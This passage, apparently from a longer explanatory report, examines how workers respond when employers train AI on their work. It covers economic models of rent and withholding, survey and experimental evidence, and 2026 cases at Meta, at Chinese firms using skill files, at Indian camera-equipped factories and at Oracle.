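A fast-learning system can also eliminate a job without automating it. If training took just over two years, the wage in the example would have to be about $1.1 million. The firm would lose money by hiring anyone, so the system would have nobody to learn from. This happens only if the firm can't convincingly turn the system off. Otherwise, the firm would hire someone at the old wage of $44,000.

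### A bonus for finishing the training

Now let the firm pay a completion bonus *b* when the system has learned the job. Finishing costs the worker her rent but earns her the bonus, so the rent needed to keep her working falls to

*V* = (*c* − *tb*)/(*s* − *t*)

If the bonus equals *c*/*s*, her rent without AI, this formula gives a rent of *c*/*s* with AI too. In the example, a bonus of $80,000 brings her rent back to $80,000 and her wage back to $44,000. She then has no reason to obstruct, because completion replaces a job worth $80,000 to her with a payment of the same amount. The firm can then train the system as fast as the technology allows. A bonus of $40,000 would remove half of her gain from AI, leaving a rent of $120,000 and a wage of $66,000.

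The $80,000 completion bonus compensates the worker for being displaced, but it also benefits the firm, and she would prefer the higher wage without the bonus. Her total gain from the job is half as large with the bonus as it was when the firm relied on wages alone.

The worker also has to believe that the firm will pay. Once the system works, the firm can avoid paying by denying that her cooperation completed it. Gans and Landry therefore expect such bonuses where both sides can verify completion and the firm can commit to a large enough payment. Ordinary severance pay might have some of the same effect if the firm gives it to workers it replaces but not to those it fires for shirking. In the model both groups leave with nothing, which probably exaggerates how much a cooperative worker loses when she is replaced.

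The large effects also depend on one worker being able to delay the training by herself, as the only specialist in a department might. Suppose instead that twelve adjusters contribute equally to a system that will take four years. Each one's cooperation adds only about 0.02 to the yearly rate of completion, and the rent she needs is about $83,500 instead of $160,000. Her wage still rises to about $65,000, almost entirely because the job will be short. She would obstruct only if the firm took about 48 years on average to catch her.

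Another weakness of the model is its assumption that workers care only about money and effort. Under that assumption, existing staff should stop working if their employer begins recording them without raising their pay. If most keep working, they may not expect replacement, or they may have motives that the model leaves out, such as pride or loyalty to customers.

### Why pay falls in one model and rises in the other

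In Cullen and colleagues' model, AI lowers the wage that the worker and the firm negotiate after the system has learned from her, because the firm then has an alternative to her and she cannot take the knowledge back. In Gans and Landry's model, the firm sets her pay when it hires her, before the system has learned anything. The firm does not yet have an alternative to her, so it must offer a wage that will get her to help create one.

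Gans and Landry suggest that both effects could occur in the same workplace, with pay rising during training and then falling for anyone who remains. Even in Cullen and colleagues' model, a worker whose data is crucial might earn a high enough wage early on to outweigh her later loss. Suppose the insurer in the first example had only one adjuster, and she couldn't withhold anything. The insurer couldn't build the system without her, so bargaining would give her $80,000 in the first period and $20,000 in the second. She would earn the same $100,000 in total as without AI, but more of it early. If there were several interchangeable adjusters, the insurer could build the system without any one of them, so none could demand the extra $30,000.

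Pay records could test this. A firm that expects its staff to resist should raise pay, or promise a bonus, once it starts training a system on the work of people it can't easily do without. If it does neither and training goes smoothly, the workers may not have been pivotal, or they may not have realized the system could replace them. Lower wages after training would fit Cullen and colleagues' account, but pay might also have fallen across the occupation, so researchers would need to compare firms that trained a system with similar firms that didn't.

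### Improving a digital twin without losing the bonus

Wu and Sundararajan also let the firm set pay after the training. In their model, the worker earns a rent because her manager can't see how hard she works. He gives her an AI twin that she can train at no cost to herself. After seeing how good the twin has become, he either uses it without her or offers her a bonus for a good result.

Let *p*₁ be the chance of a good result if she works hard with the twin, and *p*₀ the chance if she leaves the work to it. Hard work costs her *c* and raises her chance of the bonus by *p*₁ − *p*₀, so the smallest bonus that makes her work hard is *c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀). With that bonus, her average gain after the cost of her effort is *p*₀*c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

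| | Good result with her effort | Good result from the twin alone | Cost of her effort | Bonus | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | $12 | $30 | $12 |
| Training that makes her work better and easier | 90% | 40% | $10 | $20 | $8 |
| Training that mostly improves the twin alone | 90% | 60% | $12 | $40 | $24 |

The training in the middle row improves the worker's results and saves her effort, but it lowers her earnings. A good result becomes stronger evidence that she worked, so the manager can motivate her with a smaller bonus. A worker who foresees this would not train the twin in that way, even though the training is free and would raise her and the manager's combined payoff.

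She gains from the training in the last row because the twin often succeeds even when she coasts, so the manager has to offer her more to make her effort worthwhile. In Cullen and colleagues' model, by contrast, anything that improves the system's performance without her lowers her wage. The results differ because Cullen and colleagues' firm bargains with her over what she adds, while Wu and Sundararajan's manager has to pay her enough to make her try.

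But if the twin becomes good enough, the manager won't pay her to try. Suppose a good result is worth $200 more to him than a bad one. In the last row, he makes $144 on average after paying her and $120 with the twin alone, so he keeps her. If a good result is worth only $100 more, he makes $54 with her and $60 without her, so she loses the job. A worker who expects this stops training the twin before it reaches that point. Wu and Sundararajan conclude that displacement is a greater risk in low-stakes work, such as making background images for a blog, than in surgery, where even a small drop in quality can do great harm.

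Wu and Sundararajan also consider a worker who doesn't look ahead. She trains the twin as fully as she can because this makes her current work easier or more successful, and she may lose her job to it in the next period. She can be most likely to make this mistake on the tasks where training helps her most right away. She may get the job back if the twin goes out of date as products and customers change. Over a long enough period, the firm might hire her to retrain the twin, let her go, and hire her again.

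This account depends heavily on the manager being unable to see effort. Software that records how a worker does her job may also show how hard she works. If it does, the manager can pay her just enough to cover her effort, and she has no rent to protect by holding back. The model fits workers whose pay depends on results, such as freelancers, better than it fits an adjuster on a fixed salary.

### Masters who teach slowly

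Economists had already studied teachers who gain by delaying. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) models an expert who could teach a novice everything on the first day. The novice has no money to pay her upfront, and he can leave at any time with what he has learned. If she taught him everything at once, he would have no reason to stay and pay her later.

Suppose a fully trained novice produces $100,000 a year forever, and the interest rate is 5 percent. The expert could teach him enough to produce about $95,000 in the first year, then offer to teach him the rest in exchange for his savings from that year. The remaining knowledge would add about $4,800 a year to his income, which is worth $100,000 to him at the time of the offer. His savings, with interest, come to the same amount, so he is just willing to pay. The expert's earnings are worth about $95,000 at the start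 of training.

She can earn much more by teaching him in smaller steps. In the most profitable arrangement, she first gives him enough free knowledge to produce about 37 percent of his eventual output. He then hands over everything he produces in return for more knowledge each year, and his output grows by 5 percent a year until he knows everything she does. This takes about 21 years and earns her roughly $750,000. Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, call this the "1/e rule" because the starting share is 1/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718. The expert eventually teaches him everything, but society loses the output he could have produced if she had taught him sooner.

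The expert teaches even more slowly if the novice will later compete with her. Garicano and Rayo point to consulting firms that keep junior staff from specialising, which makes it harder for them to leave with a client. They also cite law firms that give young lawyers years of routine work. These examples are anecdotal, and a firm may also move new staff around to find out what they are good at. In a related model in *Working to Learn*, Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo find that deliberately slow training can persist even when the trainee has a lot of bargaining power.

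In Garicano and Rayo's model, the expert teaches slowly because the novice lacks cash. If the novice has enough money at the start, the expert sells him everything at once for its full value. An employer whose worker trains an AI system can, like the novice, end the relationship and keep whatever the system has learned. Unlike the novice, though, an insurer has the money to buy an adjuster's knowledge all at once, but it can't tell whether she has handed over all of it, which is the problem in Cullen and colleagues' model.

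The adjuster could still release what she knows in instalments and ask for payment after each one, with the insurer testing each addition on old claims. But she would need to control the pace, and screen recording takes away much of that control. She would also need to know things that the insurer couldn't get from her colleagues or the system itself. In *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025), masters lose some of their power to delay as AI improves. When a trained person working with AI produces less than about 2.7 times what AI produces alone, a master has less knowledge left to sell, and training gets shorter.

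## Surveys and experiments on whether workers hold back

Economic models assume that workers who train their replacements foresee the harm to themselves and act on it. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by telling some people that their work could train an AI system and comparing them with people who weren't told. Those who were told were more reluctant to supply data. It's less clear that they were protecting their pay, and most of the evidence concerns open refusal rather than quiet withholding.

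### What workers said they would do

In early 2025 Cullen and colleagues recruited 1,039 full-time American workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They showed each person one of two animated videos, chosen at random and about two minutes long. Both explained that AI can talk to customers, file expense reports and prepare a consultant's slides, that it never needs sleep, and that a company can copy it to thousands of places at once. Only one explained that employers can train these systems on recordings of their staff.

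Both groups therefore heard that AI might take over some of their tasks, so any difference between them should come mostly from learning about training data. But the videos weren't perfectly matched, because the one about training data also warned that a model can go on using a person's expertise after she leaves her job, which may have alarmed people more than anything in the other video.

Cullen and colleagues then asked three questions about which data would be most useful for training particular AI models. People who had seen the ordinary video got about one right on average, and the informed group got about one and a half, so some people had learned the lesson but far from all.

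The next table comes from the September 2025 draft of the study. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the choice of video made no difference.

| Answer | Ordinary video | Training-data video | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling to give a recorded demonstration | 12% | 15% | 0.24 |
| Unwilling to document their work in detail | 10% | 14% | 0.03 |
| Unwilling to accept more monitoring | 20% | 24% | 0.07 |
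| Unwilling to share work-related personal messages | 18% | 24% | 0.08 |
| Unwilling to share their personal AI prompts | 18% | 24% | 0.06 |
| Would work more slowly if monitored | 11% | 13% | 0.36 |
| Would do worse work if monitored | 8% | 8% | 0.88 |
| Would use monitored systems less | 18% | 23% | 0.06 |

The questions about messages and prompts went only to the roughly 60 percent of people who had said theirs contained something useful to their employer.

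When Cullen and colleagues averaged the five kinds of unwillingness, the figure rose from 13 to 17 percent, which is unlikely to be chance. Most of the individual gaps could be chance, but nearly all point the same way. The workers seem to have preferred ways of hiding knowledge that wouldn't hurt their output. Hardly anyone reacted to the video by planning to do as Roy's drill operators had done and work more slowly or badly. The gap was also small for recorded demonstrations, which are among the most useful things an AI system could get from workers.

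Even in the informed group, no more than a quarter of people said they were unwilling on any given item. These answers are also stated intentions about hypothetical requests. Someone who tells a researcher that she wouldn't document her work might well do it when her manager asks. Others may have guessed what the video was for and given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But a worker who already leaves things out of her documents might not admit it in a survey, so the results could either overstate or understate how much workers hold back.

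### What they did with their own survey data

The participants in this experiment also had a second job that AI threatens, answering surveys. Companies are building "synthetic panels", AI models that predict how different kinds of people would answer a questionnaire, which market researchers can use in place of human respondents. Cullen and colleagues described a project of this kind and asked participants whether their answers from that day's survey could be used for it. Of those who had seen the ordinary video, 95 percent agreed, compared with 92 percent of the informed group. The decision involved real data, but no payment depended on it, and the difference was only marginally significant.

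They also asked what people would charge for a further 100-minute survey to train the model. Half of the participants, chosen at random, first read a reminder that the researchers might use someone else's data if the price was too high.

| Average price asked | Ordinary video | Training-data video |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | $49 | $63 |
| Reminder that others could be used instead | $37 | $42 |

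The informed group asked for more in both cases, but neither difference is statistically significant. The reminder seems to have mattered more: prices with the reminder were about a quarter lower among people who had seen the ordinary video and a third lower in the informed group. We would expect this if people accept less once they realise their own choice won't decide the outcome. These prices are only what people said they would require, and anyone who expected to haggle had a reason to start high.

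A March 2026 version of the study offered participants a $10 bonus for their past survey data. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, this version had 971 participants, and the training-data video now mentioned that their own survey responses could train AI. In the informed group, 41 percent refused the offer, compared with 25 percent of the control group. With nearly 500 people in each group, that gap is far too large to be due to chance. Informed participants were also less willing to take future surveys at their existing rate of pay.

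These results are much stronger than the 2025 ones because people who refused gave up $10. But the two versions don't establish a trend, because their offers differed. Among people who had not learned about training data, 5 percent refused to share in 2025, when they were offered nothing, and 25 percent refused in 2026, when they were offered $10. Offering more money doesn't usually make people less willing to sell, but the 2026 offer covered past survey data as well as that day's answers, and the $10 may have suggested to people that their data was valuable. Since the refusal rate depends heavily on how researchers ask, the gap between people who had learned about training data and those who had not is more informative than the 41 percent.

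### Why someone might turn down ten dollars

A person may refuse to sell her survey answers to protect her future income, or because she dislikes strangers having her data, objects to AI in general, or thinks $10 is too little. People who would refuse regardless of what they had just watched should be equally common in both groups, so they can't explain the gap. But the video could have strengthened all of these motives, so the gap may not be due to concern about income alone.

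Withholding data to protect one's income makes sense only if one person's data affects the outcome. Suppose a participant earns $2,000 a year from surveys and would lose five years of that income, or $10,000, if the synthetic panel worked well. Giving up $10 to withhold her answers is worthwhile only if doing so lowers the chance of that loss by more than one in a thousand. With 970 other people in the same study and many more on the website, it almost certainly doesn't, so a purely selfish participant who did this calculation would have taken the money. Some participants may have overestimated how much their own data mattered, or reasoned, as many voters do, that they should act as they would want everyone in their position to act.

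Some answers in the 2025 draft also suggest that fear of replacement wasn't the main motive. Cullen and colleagues asked whether people would accept a pay cut in return for a ban on monitoring at work, or for a ban on using AI to automate the core of their job. The informed group was 10 percent more likely than the control group to accept a cut for the monitoring ban, but only 3 percent more likely for the automation ban. Someone afraid of losing her job to AI should care about the automation ban at least as much. But a ban on monitoring would also cut off the training data, and both videos had already raised the subject of automation. Only about a third of participants expected AI to be able to do most of their job within five years, with or without human oversight.

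Workers may also hold back out of resentment. A person can think it unfair for her employer to take her know-how for free even if she expects to keep her job. After the training-data video, the share of people who strongly disagreed that employers should own the records of their work rose from 6 to 11 percent.

Song and colleagues came closer to separating these motives by keeping the material the same and changing only who would reuse it. Their professionals refused more often when AI systems would reuse their knowledge than when other people would. A general wish for privacy can't easily explain that difference, since people usually mind a colleague reading their notes at least as much as they mind a machine reading them. Those deciding about human reuse tended to talk about helping others, while those deciding about AI talked about losing control of their knowledge, being replaced, and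 what the organisation might later do with that knowledge. These reasons mix self-protection with distrust of AI, and seven refusals of AI reuse are too few to separate the two with much confidence.

Song and colleagues also looked at what people released once they had agreed to share. Participants could release their finished work, their written reasoning and their conversations with simulated coworkers separately. How often they released each of these didn't differ significantly between human and AI reuse, so the type of reuse mainly affected whether people shared at all. This is mild evidence against selective withholding, though the groups were too small to rule it out. Participants who agreed to AI reuse withheld their conversations more often than their finished work or reasoning, saying that the conversations contained sensitive information or that an AI system might misread the context.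 An employer who noticed that only the conversations were missing might suspect these participants of guarding their expertise, even though some were protecting a colleague's private information.

Participants in that study could not lose a job over their answers, and those in the Prolific experiments were not dealing with their own employers. A trial near Delhi, which Chhina and K. (2026) registered in August as *The Price of Obsolescence*, is meant to fill part of this gap. They plan to interview 600 to 700 workers from textile, electronics and other factories. Each worker will name the smallest extra daily payment she would accept to wear a head-mounted camera on the job, as some Indian factory workers already do. The researchers will tell only some workers, chosen at random, that the footage will train a machine that could replace them. Every worker will name one price for her own employer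 and another for an outside research organisation.

The two prices should help explain what bothers people. If learning about the machine raises both by the same amount, workers probably object to the machine or fear for the whole trade. If it raises the employer's price more, they may be worried about their own jobs. A worker may also name a low price for the employer because she feels unable to refuse, so the researchers will ask how free she feels to turn down each buyer. They will also ask whether she thinks somebody else would make the recording if she didn't, which directly measures whether workers believe they are pivotal.

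The trial is due to finish in December 2027. Its camera offers are hypothetical, so it will measure the payment workers say they would accept, not how they work while wearing a head camera. A worker who accepts the payment could still slow down or save her best technique for a day without the camera.

### People who changed their play to train an AI

These studies mostly dealt with people refusing to supply data rather than distorting it. The best experimental evidence that people will change their behaviour because an AI is learning from it comes from a setting where no participant's job was at stake.

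Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything, so a responder who cares only about money should accept even $1 out of $10. Many people reject such offers because they find them insulting. Treiman and colleagues told some responders that their choices would train an AI to make proposals, and those responders rejected more unfair offers than the others did.

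Across five experiments, participants gave up money to teach the AI to be fair, even when they would never face the AI they were training and so had nothing to gain from improving it. When they came back to play again, they still rejected more unfair offers, although the researchers had told them that their choices would no longer train anything. *Partisan by proxy*, a 2026 preprint by the same three researchers, reports that favouritism towards one's own group also biases how people train an AI.

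It is debatable whether this was distortion. The responders' choices misrepresented how they would normally play, so a developer who wanted to predict ordinary human behaviour would have got a worse model. But the responders may have thought they were showing the AI the right way to behave, in which case their choices were an honest lesson. Similarly, an insurance adjuster who thinks her company is too stingy could approve every borderline claim while a system is learning from her, and the system would then learn a policy the company didn't choose.

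These experiments show that people will accept a small loss to influence an AI, even when the effect is uncertain and they gain nothing personally. This makes it more plausible that workers would distort their demonstrations or ratings to save their own jobs. But the responders were trying to make the system better by their own standards, and sabotaging it would require a different motive. The result could equally mean that workers who care about their customers will take extra trouble to teach an AI well.

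### Hiding knowledge from colleagues

Research on workers who withhold knowledge long predates concerns about AI training data. *Knowledge hiding in organizations* (Connelly, Zweig and colleagues, 2012) defined knowledge hiding as a deliberate attempt to withhold or conceal something that another person has asked for, and found three forms of it. In evasive hiding, a worker gives a misleading answer or promises a fuller one she doesn't intend to give. In playing dumb, she pretends not to know. In rationalised hiding, she explains why she can't tell, for instance because the information is confidential. Rationalised hiding may involve no deception, so a survey that adds the three forms together will count some honest refusals as hiding.

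In *Understanding counterproductive knowledge behavior*, Serenko and Bontis (2016) surveyed 691 employees of 15 North American credit unions and found that those who felt less secure in their jobs reported more knowledge hiding. A knowledge-management system or a formal policy on sharing made no difference, but a workplace culture that favoured sharing was associated with less hiding. Employees also tended to believe that their coworkers hid more than they did, which suggests that they underestimate their own hiding, overestimate that of their coworkers, or both. Ekelhart and colleagues point to more recent research that links insecurity about AI and automation to knowledge hiding.

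Studies like these mostly measure a correlation. A bad manager may make an employee both insecure and secretive, without the insecurity causing the secrecy. The studies also ask about hiding knowledge from people, not from AI systems. Serenko and Bontis found signs that workers repay hiding with hiding, so a worker who refuses to help a colleague may be refused help later. Workers don't run that risk with an AI system, and leaving a line out of a document is less awkward than lying to someone at the next desk, so they might hide more from a system than from each other. But they might hide less, because a manager is usually behind the system's request.

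A 2025 survey by the Adaptavist Group, a technology consultancy, has the same limitation. It reported that 35 percent of knowledge workers were "gatekeeping" what they knew to protect their jobs, and that 38 percent were reluctant to train colleagues in their own areas of strength. Press coverage connected these figures to fear of AI, but workers who won't train a colleague may fear competition from that colleague rather than from AI. Adaptavist also sells collaboration software and advice to companies, so it had a commercial interest in finding that workers were hoarding knowledge.

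### What "sabotaging AI" means in a survey

The most widely quoted figure comes from a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. In the survey, 29 percent of employees said they deliberately undermined their company's AI strategy, according to *Anställda saboterar företagets AI* (Colliander, 2026), an article in the Swedish business paper Realtid. Among Gen Z workers, the youngest group, the figure was 44 percent.

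Undermining an AI strategy can include much more than withholding training data. A similar survey that Writer published in 2025 gave refusing to use AI tools or their output as its example of sabotage. An employee might refuse because the tool makes mistakes, because checking its work takes longer than doing the job herself, or because nobody has shown her how to use it. In none of these cases is she trying to keep her knowledge from a system. Her refusal can deprive the system of her corrections only if the company was collecting them.

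The label also suits the company that chose it. A firm that sells AI has reason to prefer "employees are sabotaging the strategy" to "employees don't find the tools useful", because the first blames staff and gives customers a reason to buy more training and support. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, a Fortune article (Lichtenberg, 2026), has since added a possible motive. It cites Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who thinks that AI is squeezing wages while leaving the number of jobs unchanged. If so, workers would have good reason to resist, like the adjuster in Cullen and colleagues' model, who keeps her job but loses part of her pay. But even if AI is squeezing wages, that may not be why any of these employees refused to use a chatbot.

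A more useful survey would ask about a particular act and the reason for it, such as whether the respondent had in the past month left something out of a written procedure because an AI system might learn from it. Since people may not want to admit this, researchers could use a list experiment, which doesn't require anyone to say whether they did it. Half of the respondents would get four harmless statements, and the other half would get the same four plus the sensitive one. Both groups would report only how many of the statements are true of them. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, about 20 percent of workers have done it.

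## Employers that record or document their staff to build AI

Most of the people in these surveys were responding to a hypothetical request, but in 2026 employees of Meta, Chinese technology firms and Indian textile factories faced real ones. Most of the evidence on how they reacted comes from journalists, who can see a protest much more easily than a line missing from a document. These cases are therefore better evidence about open resistance than about quiet withholding.

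### Meta's recordings of computer use

Meta called its recording project the Model Capability Initiative. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, reported that the software ran only in designated work apps and websites. It covered US employees and contingent workers, who saw a pop-up asking them to enable it, according to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*. But they could not opt out. Platformer noted that Meta couldn't run the programme in Europe because of privacy law and worker protections there.

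Meta told its staff that the data would help its models with things they were bad at, such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help by doing their normal work. The company promised not to use the recordings in performance reviews. In the same week, it confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

A single employee could have achieved little by hiding how she used a dropdown menu, since thousands of colleagues were supplying the same data. But the staff as a whole may have been supplying data that Meta couldn't easily buy. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes leaked audio in which Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that AI models learn by watching "really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average considerably more intelligent than the contractors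 it could hire to produce such data. If he was right, employees had more to gain from protesting jointly, which might end the recording for everyone, than from hiding things individually.

Meta employees also protested together. On 12 May they put up flyers in at least five US offices asking colleagues to sign a petition (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*). The flyers asked whether people wanted to work at the "Employee Data Extraction Factory", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also cited the US National Labor Relations Act, which protects workers who organise to improve their conditions. More than 1,800 people eventually signed the petition. In Britain a group of employees began a union drive, although Meta had installed the software only on computers in the United States.

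It's hard to say how much Meta employees' objections were about being replaced. Reuters reported that many employees thought they were helping design their own "bot replacements" through the software. But their *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models* argued from privacy, consent and data security, and didn't mention job losses. It also objected that executives had been able to opt out. The petitioners may have picked the arguments most likely to succeed, so the petition may not reflect all their motives.

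A London organiser told Bansal that colleagues had considered high pay a fair trade for the risk of layoff, until they were also monitored and disrespected. Meta also moved about 7,000 people into AI teams that spring. One person facing such a move asked on an internal chat whether they could swap places with someone being laid off. The question was probably half a joke, but someone who would rather be laid off than train the model isn't trying to protect their job.

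In June, besides the half-hour pauses, Meta offered some staff a full exemption from tracking. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*, reports that the exemption covered remote workers with limited bandwidth, people who regularly handled sensitive information, and people who couldn't keep their laptops plugged in. These concessions addressed complaints about privacy and battery life, but staff whose only objection was that they were training their replacements still couldn't opt out.

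A Meta engineer could, however, have used the pauses to withhold what she knew. If she had stopped the recording whenever she reached the difficult part of a job, she would have produced as much as before, but for the next few weeks Meta would have recorded only her routine work, such as answering email. Meta couldn't have detected this by counting her pauses, because she might have paused for private reasons, such as booking a medical appointment. She could also have moved some work into an app that Meta didn't record. No Meta employee is publicly known to have done either for this purpose.

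Meta suspended the whole programme on 22 June. Stan (2026), in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, links the suspension to the exposure of sensitive data. WIRED reported that the exposed data filled 45,000 internal tables, included private conversations and performance information, and was accessible to anyone in the company. According to Quartz (2026), an employee's formal security complaint led to the pause. Bosworth, the chief technology officer, later said that a researcher had put the data "in a place it wasn't supposed to go" (Business Insider, *Meta paused AI training on employee keystrokes*). Meta said it had no sign that any employee had improperly looked at the data.

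The petition had warned of such a leak a month earlier, which probably made the programme harder to defend afterwards. But the order of events suggests that protest led to the pauses and the data exposure led to the suspension. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, also attributed the suspension to the exposure rather than to the staff's displeasure. All of this could have happened without employees withholding any knowledge.

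Business Standard reported that the programme was still suspended in mid-September. Meta had not cancelled it and indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. The company has not explained how it used the recordings or said whether it trained any model on them, so outsiders cannot tell what it gained or lost.

*Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the AI wasn't good enough, so in August Meta dropped a plan to lay off thousands more people. This doesn't show whether staff held back knowledge, because the recordings had run for only about two months and there is no evidence connecting them to the decision.

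### Skill files and "anti-distillation" in China

Meta recorded its employees as they worked. Many Chinese firms have asked staff to write agent skills instead. Workers call this distillation, a machine-learning term for training one model to imitate another.

Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, released the best-known tool of this kind, colleague.skill, in late March. Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) says Zhou wanted to preserve his team's institutional memory. The program used data from the office apps Feishu and DingTalk to write weekly reports, carry out routine workflows and review code. Within days, nearly 15,000 people had starred it on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Others began using it for "refining colleagues", which made Zhou uncomfortable.

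Zhou himself cooperated willingly. He built the tool and wanted his team to remember how it does things, so he had little reason to keep his knowledge out of it. People whose messages someone else feeds into the tool may feel differently, and they may not know it has happened.

Much of the tool's fame came from jokes. Jiang, in *Colleague Skill*, described it as a meme among young workers worried about their jobs, and noted that the project also claimed to distil Steve Jobs and the Buddha. The World of Chinese (2026) collected office jokes, including one that some colleagues, once distilled, would only make the AI worse. The jokes may reflect fear, but they aren't evidence of how many employers were distilling their staff.

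China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* reports that Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a legal background, thought it unfair that employees became more replaceable the more enthusiastically they worked and the more detail they put in their weekly reports. Within days she had released a countermeasure called anti-distillation.skill. According to Global Neighbours' *When employees leave their AI clones carry on working*, employees can use the tool to "wash" the knowledge documents their managers request. It replaces the valuable parts with text that is correct but useless, and employees keep the real version for themselves.

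Here is what a tool like this might do to two lines from the insurance adjuster's page on leaks. The example is invented.

| What she wrote | After washing |
|---|---|
| Pay for a gradual leak if it was inside a wall and the customer reported it within two weeks of finding it. | Assess each leak on its merits, considering its location and how promptly the customer reported it. |
| If the stain has several rings but the skirting board is straight, ask how often the family used the washing machine that week. | Examine the stain carefully and ask the customer any relevant questions. |

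Everything in the right-hand column is true, so this is withholding, not distortion. It's also harder to detect than a blank page, because the washed document has the right length and headings, and a manager who has never handled a leak could easily accept it. The tool also lowers *c*, the cost of holding back, because writing a document that looks plausible but says little takes time and some skill by hand.

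A test on old claims would soon show that an AI agent working from a page with the adjuster's two-week rule removed could not tell which leaks to pay for. If the adjuster told a colleague about the rule on DingTalk last spring, colleague.skill could still find it there.

A second, more selective tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps a worker identify the skills that would be hardest to replace, such as critical judgement, and withhold them while handing over standard procedures, according to Caixin. An economist would advise something similar, because the employer could easily get the standard procedures from someone else, and documenting them accurately makes the worker look cooperative.

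The anti-distillation tool attracted more than four million views, which is evidence that the idea appealed to people, as the surveys had already suggested. The views don't show how many people, if any, used the tool on a real document. Watching a video about it carries no risk, while handing a washed document to a manager might get someone fired.

Caixin's other cases involve less resistance. Xu Kejia, a Stanford student, took an internship at a Chinese technology company to write animation scripts and found her real task was teaching an AI to write with a human feel, which often took longer than writing the script herself. She said the people who train AI might become obsolete, but she did the work. An engineer at a cloud provider in Seattle said his team had encoded its experience in skills for reviewing code as a matter of routine.

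After Li Yao, a video editor, resigned, she discovered that her old employer was using an AI copy of her voice in advertisements. She now spends evenings finding and reporting these ads, but new ones soon appear. Workers who record their voices for a video have little reason to think about what else the recordings could be used for, and by the time they find out, it's too late to hold anything back.

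### Cameras on the factory floor in India

A language model can learn from text, but a robot has to learn how hands move to fold a towel or pack a box. Developers want millions of hours of video filmed from the worker's point of view, which the industry calls egocentric data. India has become an important place to collect it.

NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes three men handing out head cameras and smart glasses at Texworth, a textile factory in the southern city of Karur. Shoba Kirubakaran, 40, was packing aprons in plastic. It was the third time she had been told to wear a camera, and she said nobody had explained why. She learned from the reporter that the footage was for training robots. She has worked at the factory for ten years, earns $90 a month, and said this was the only job she knew how to do.

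Kirubakaran therefore had a great deal to lose if a robot took over her job, but the third premise of the argument, that the worker realises what she may lose by sharing, was false until a journalist arrived. Even if she had known, she could have done little. If a developer needs a million hours of footage, someone who wears a camera for ten hours supplies a hundred-thousandth of it. If she had packed aprons slowly or clumsily, her supervisor would have noticed long before it affected any robot.

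It is also unclear whether people in Karur will use the robot. One household robot sells for $20,000, which is more than eighteen years of her wages, not counting electricity. Ravi Shankar, who runs Objectways, a company in Karur that collects this kind of footage and sells it to AI developers, told NPR that he expects robots to be more expensive than Indian workers. His Indian clients want them for jobs they can't fill, such as tapping rubber trees or dusting solar panels in remote places. Shankar has an obvious interest in reassuring people, but Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, who calls the unexplained filming exploitation, agrees with him about the cost. The first workers to lose jobs to robots trained in Karur may be in richer countries.

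Other people in India take part willingly because they are paid by the hour for the footage. Employees at Objectways know what their footage is for. Young men with cameras on their heads screw bottle tops on and off about a hundred times while holding claws like a robot's, and a woman films herself chopping onions in an imitation kitchen. Making these recordings is their job, so they lose nothing by doing it well, at least until developers have enough footage. The registered trial near Delhi should show how much extra pay factory workers would want once they know what the cameras are for.

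### The Oracle staff who documented their work

Former employees of Oracle, an American business-software company, say they trained AI systems and then lost their jobs. BB.LV's *Programmers Were Forced to Train the Artificial Intelligence That Eventually Replaced Them* (2026), which retells a report in *Time*, says the company had asked staff to describe their work so that its AI could learn it. Some feared at the time that the system would replace them but trained it anyway. One said AI was "the only way to handle our workload" because they were falling behind on every deadline.

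Heavy workloads give employees a reason to cooperate that the economic models mostly leave out. An employee who keeps her knowledge from the system has to go on doing all the work herself. The possible loss of her job to AI is months or years away, while missing a deadline this week may also get her fired. An employer that assigns more work and then offers an AI tool to help with it discourages holding back without having to detect it.

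The evidence that AI replaced these people is weaker than the headline suggests. BB.LV says that 30,000 people were laid off in a month and that a neural network took over. Some of them had documented their work, but that doesn't show that a system now does it, let alone the work of all 30,000. A company may lay people off to save money, then get less done or give more work to those who stay. The former employees were also speaking after losing their jobs, when a request to document a workflow could seem more sinister than it had at the time.

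Bansal reported that more than 600 laid-off employees signed a letter asking Oracle for better severance and longer health cover. Oracle answered that it would accept only individual letters. The employees sent those too, but nothing happened. They had nothing left to bargain with, since the company already had their documents.

### Awareness, refusal and leaving

Workers could respond deliberately only if they knew what the data was for, and how they responded depended on how the employer collected it. Meta's software recorded whatever happened on the screen, and the practical way to stop it was to get Meta to turn it off. A Chinese employee writing a skill file chooses every sentence, so a tool that removes the substance from those sentences is useful to her. If quiet withholding is common anywhere, it is probably in documents like these, where a reporter has almost no chance of seeing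 it.

Whether workers can object safely also matters. Meta's petitioners signed their complaint and could cite a law that protects organising. Many were well paid, and some had probably saved enough to take a risk. Kirubakaran had neither advantage. An employee who doesn't dare refuse may be more tempted to hand in a washed document, although she also has more to fear if her manager finds out.

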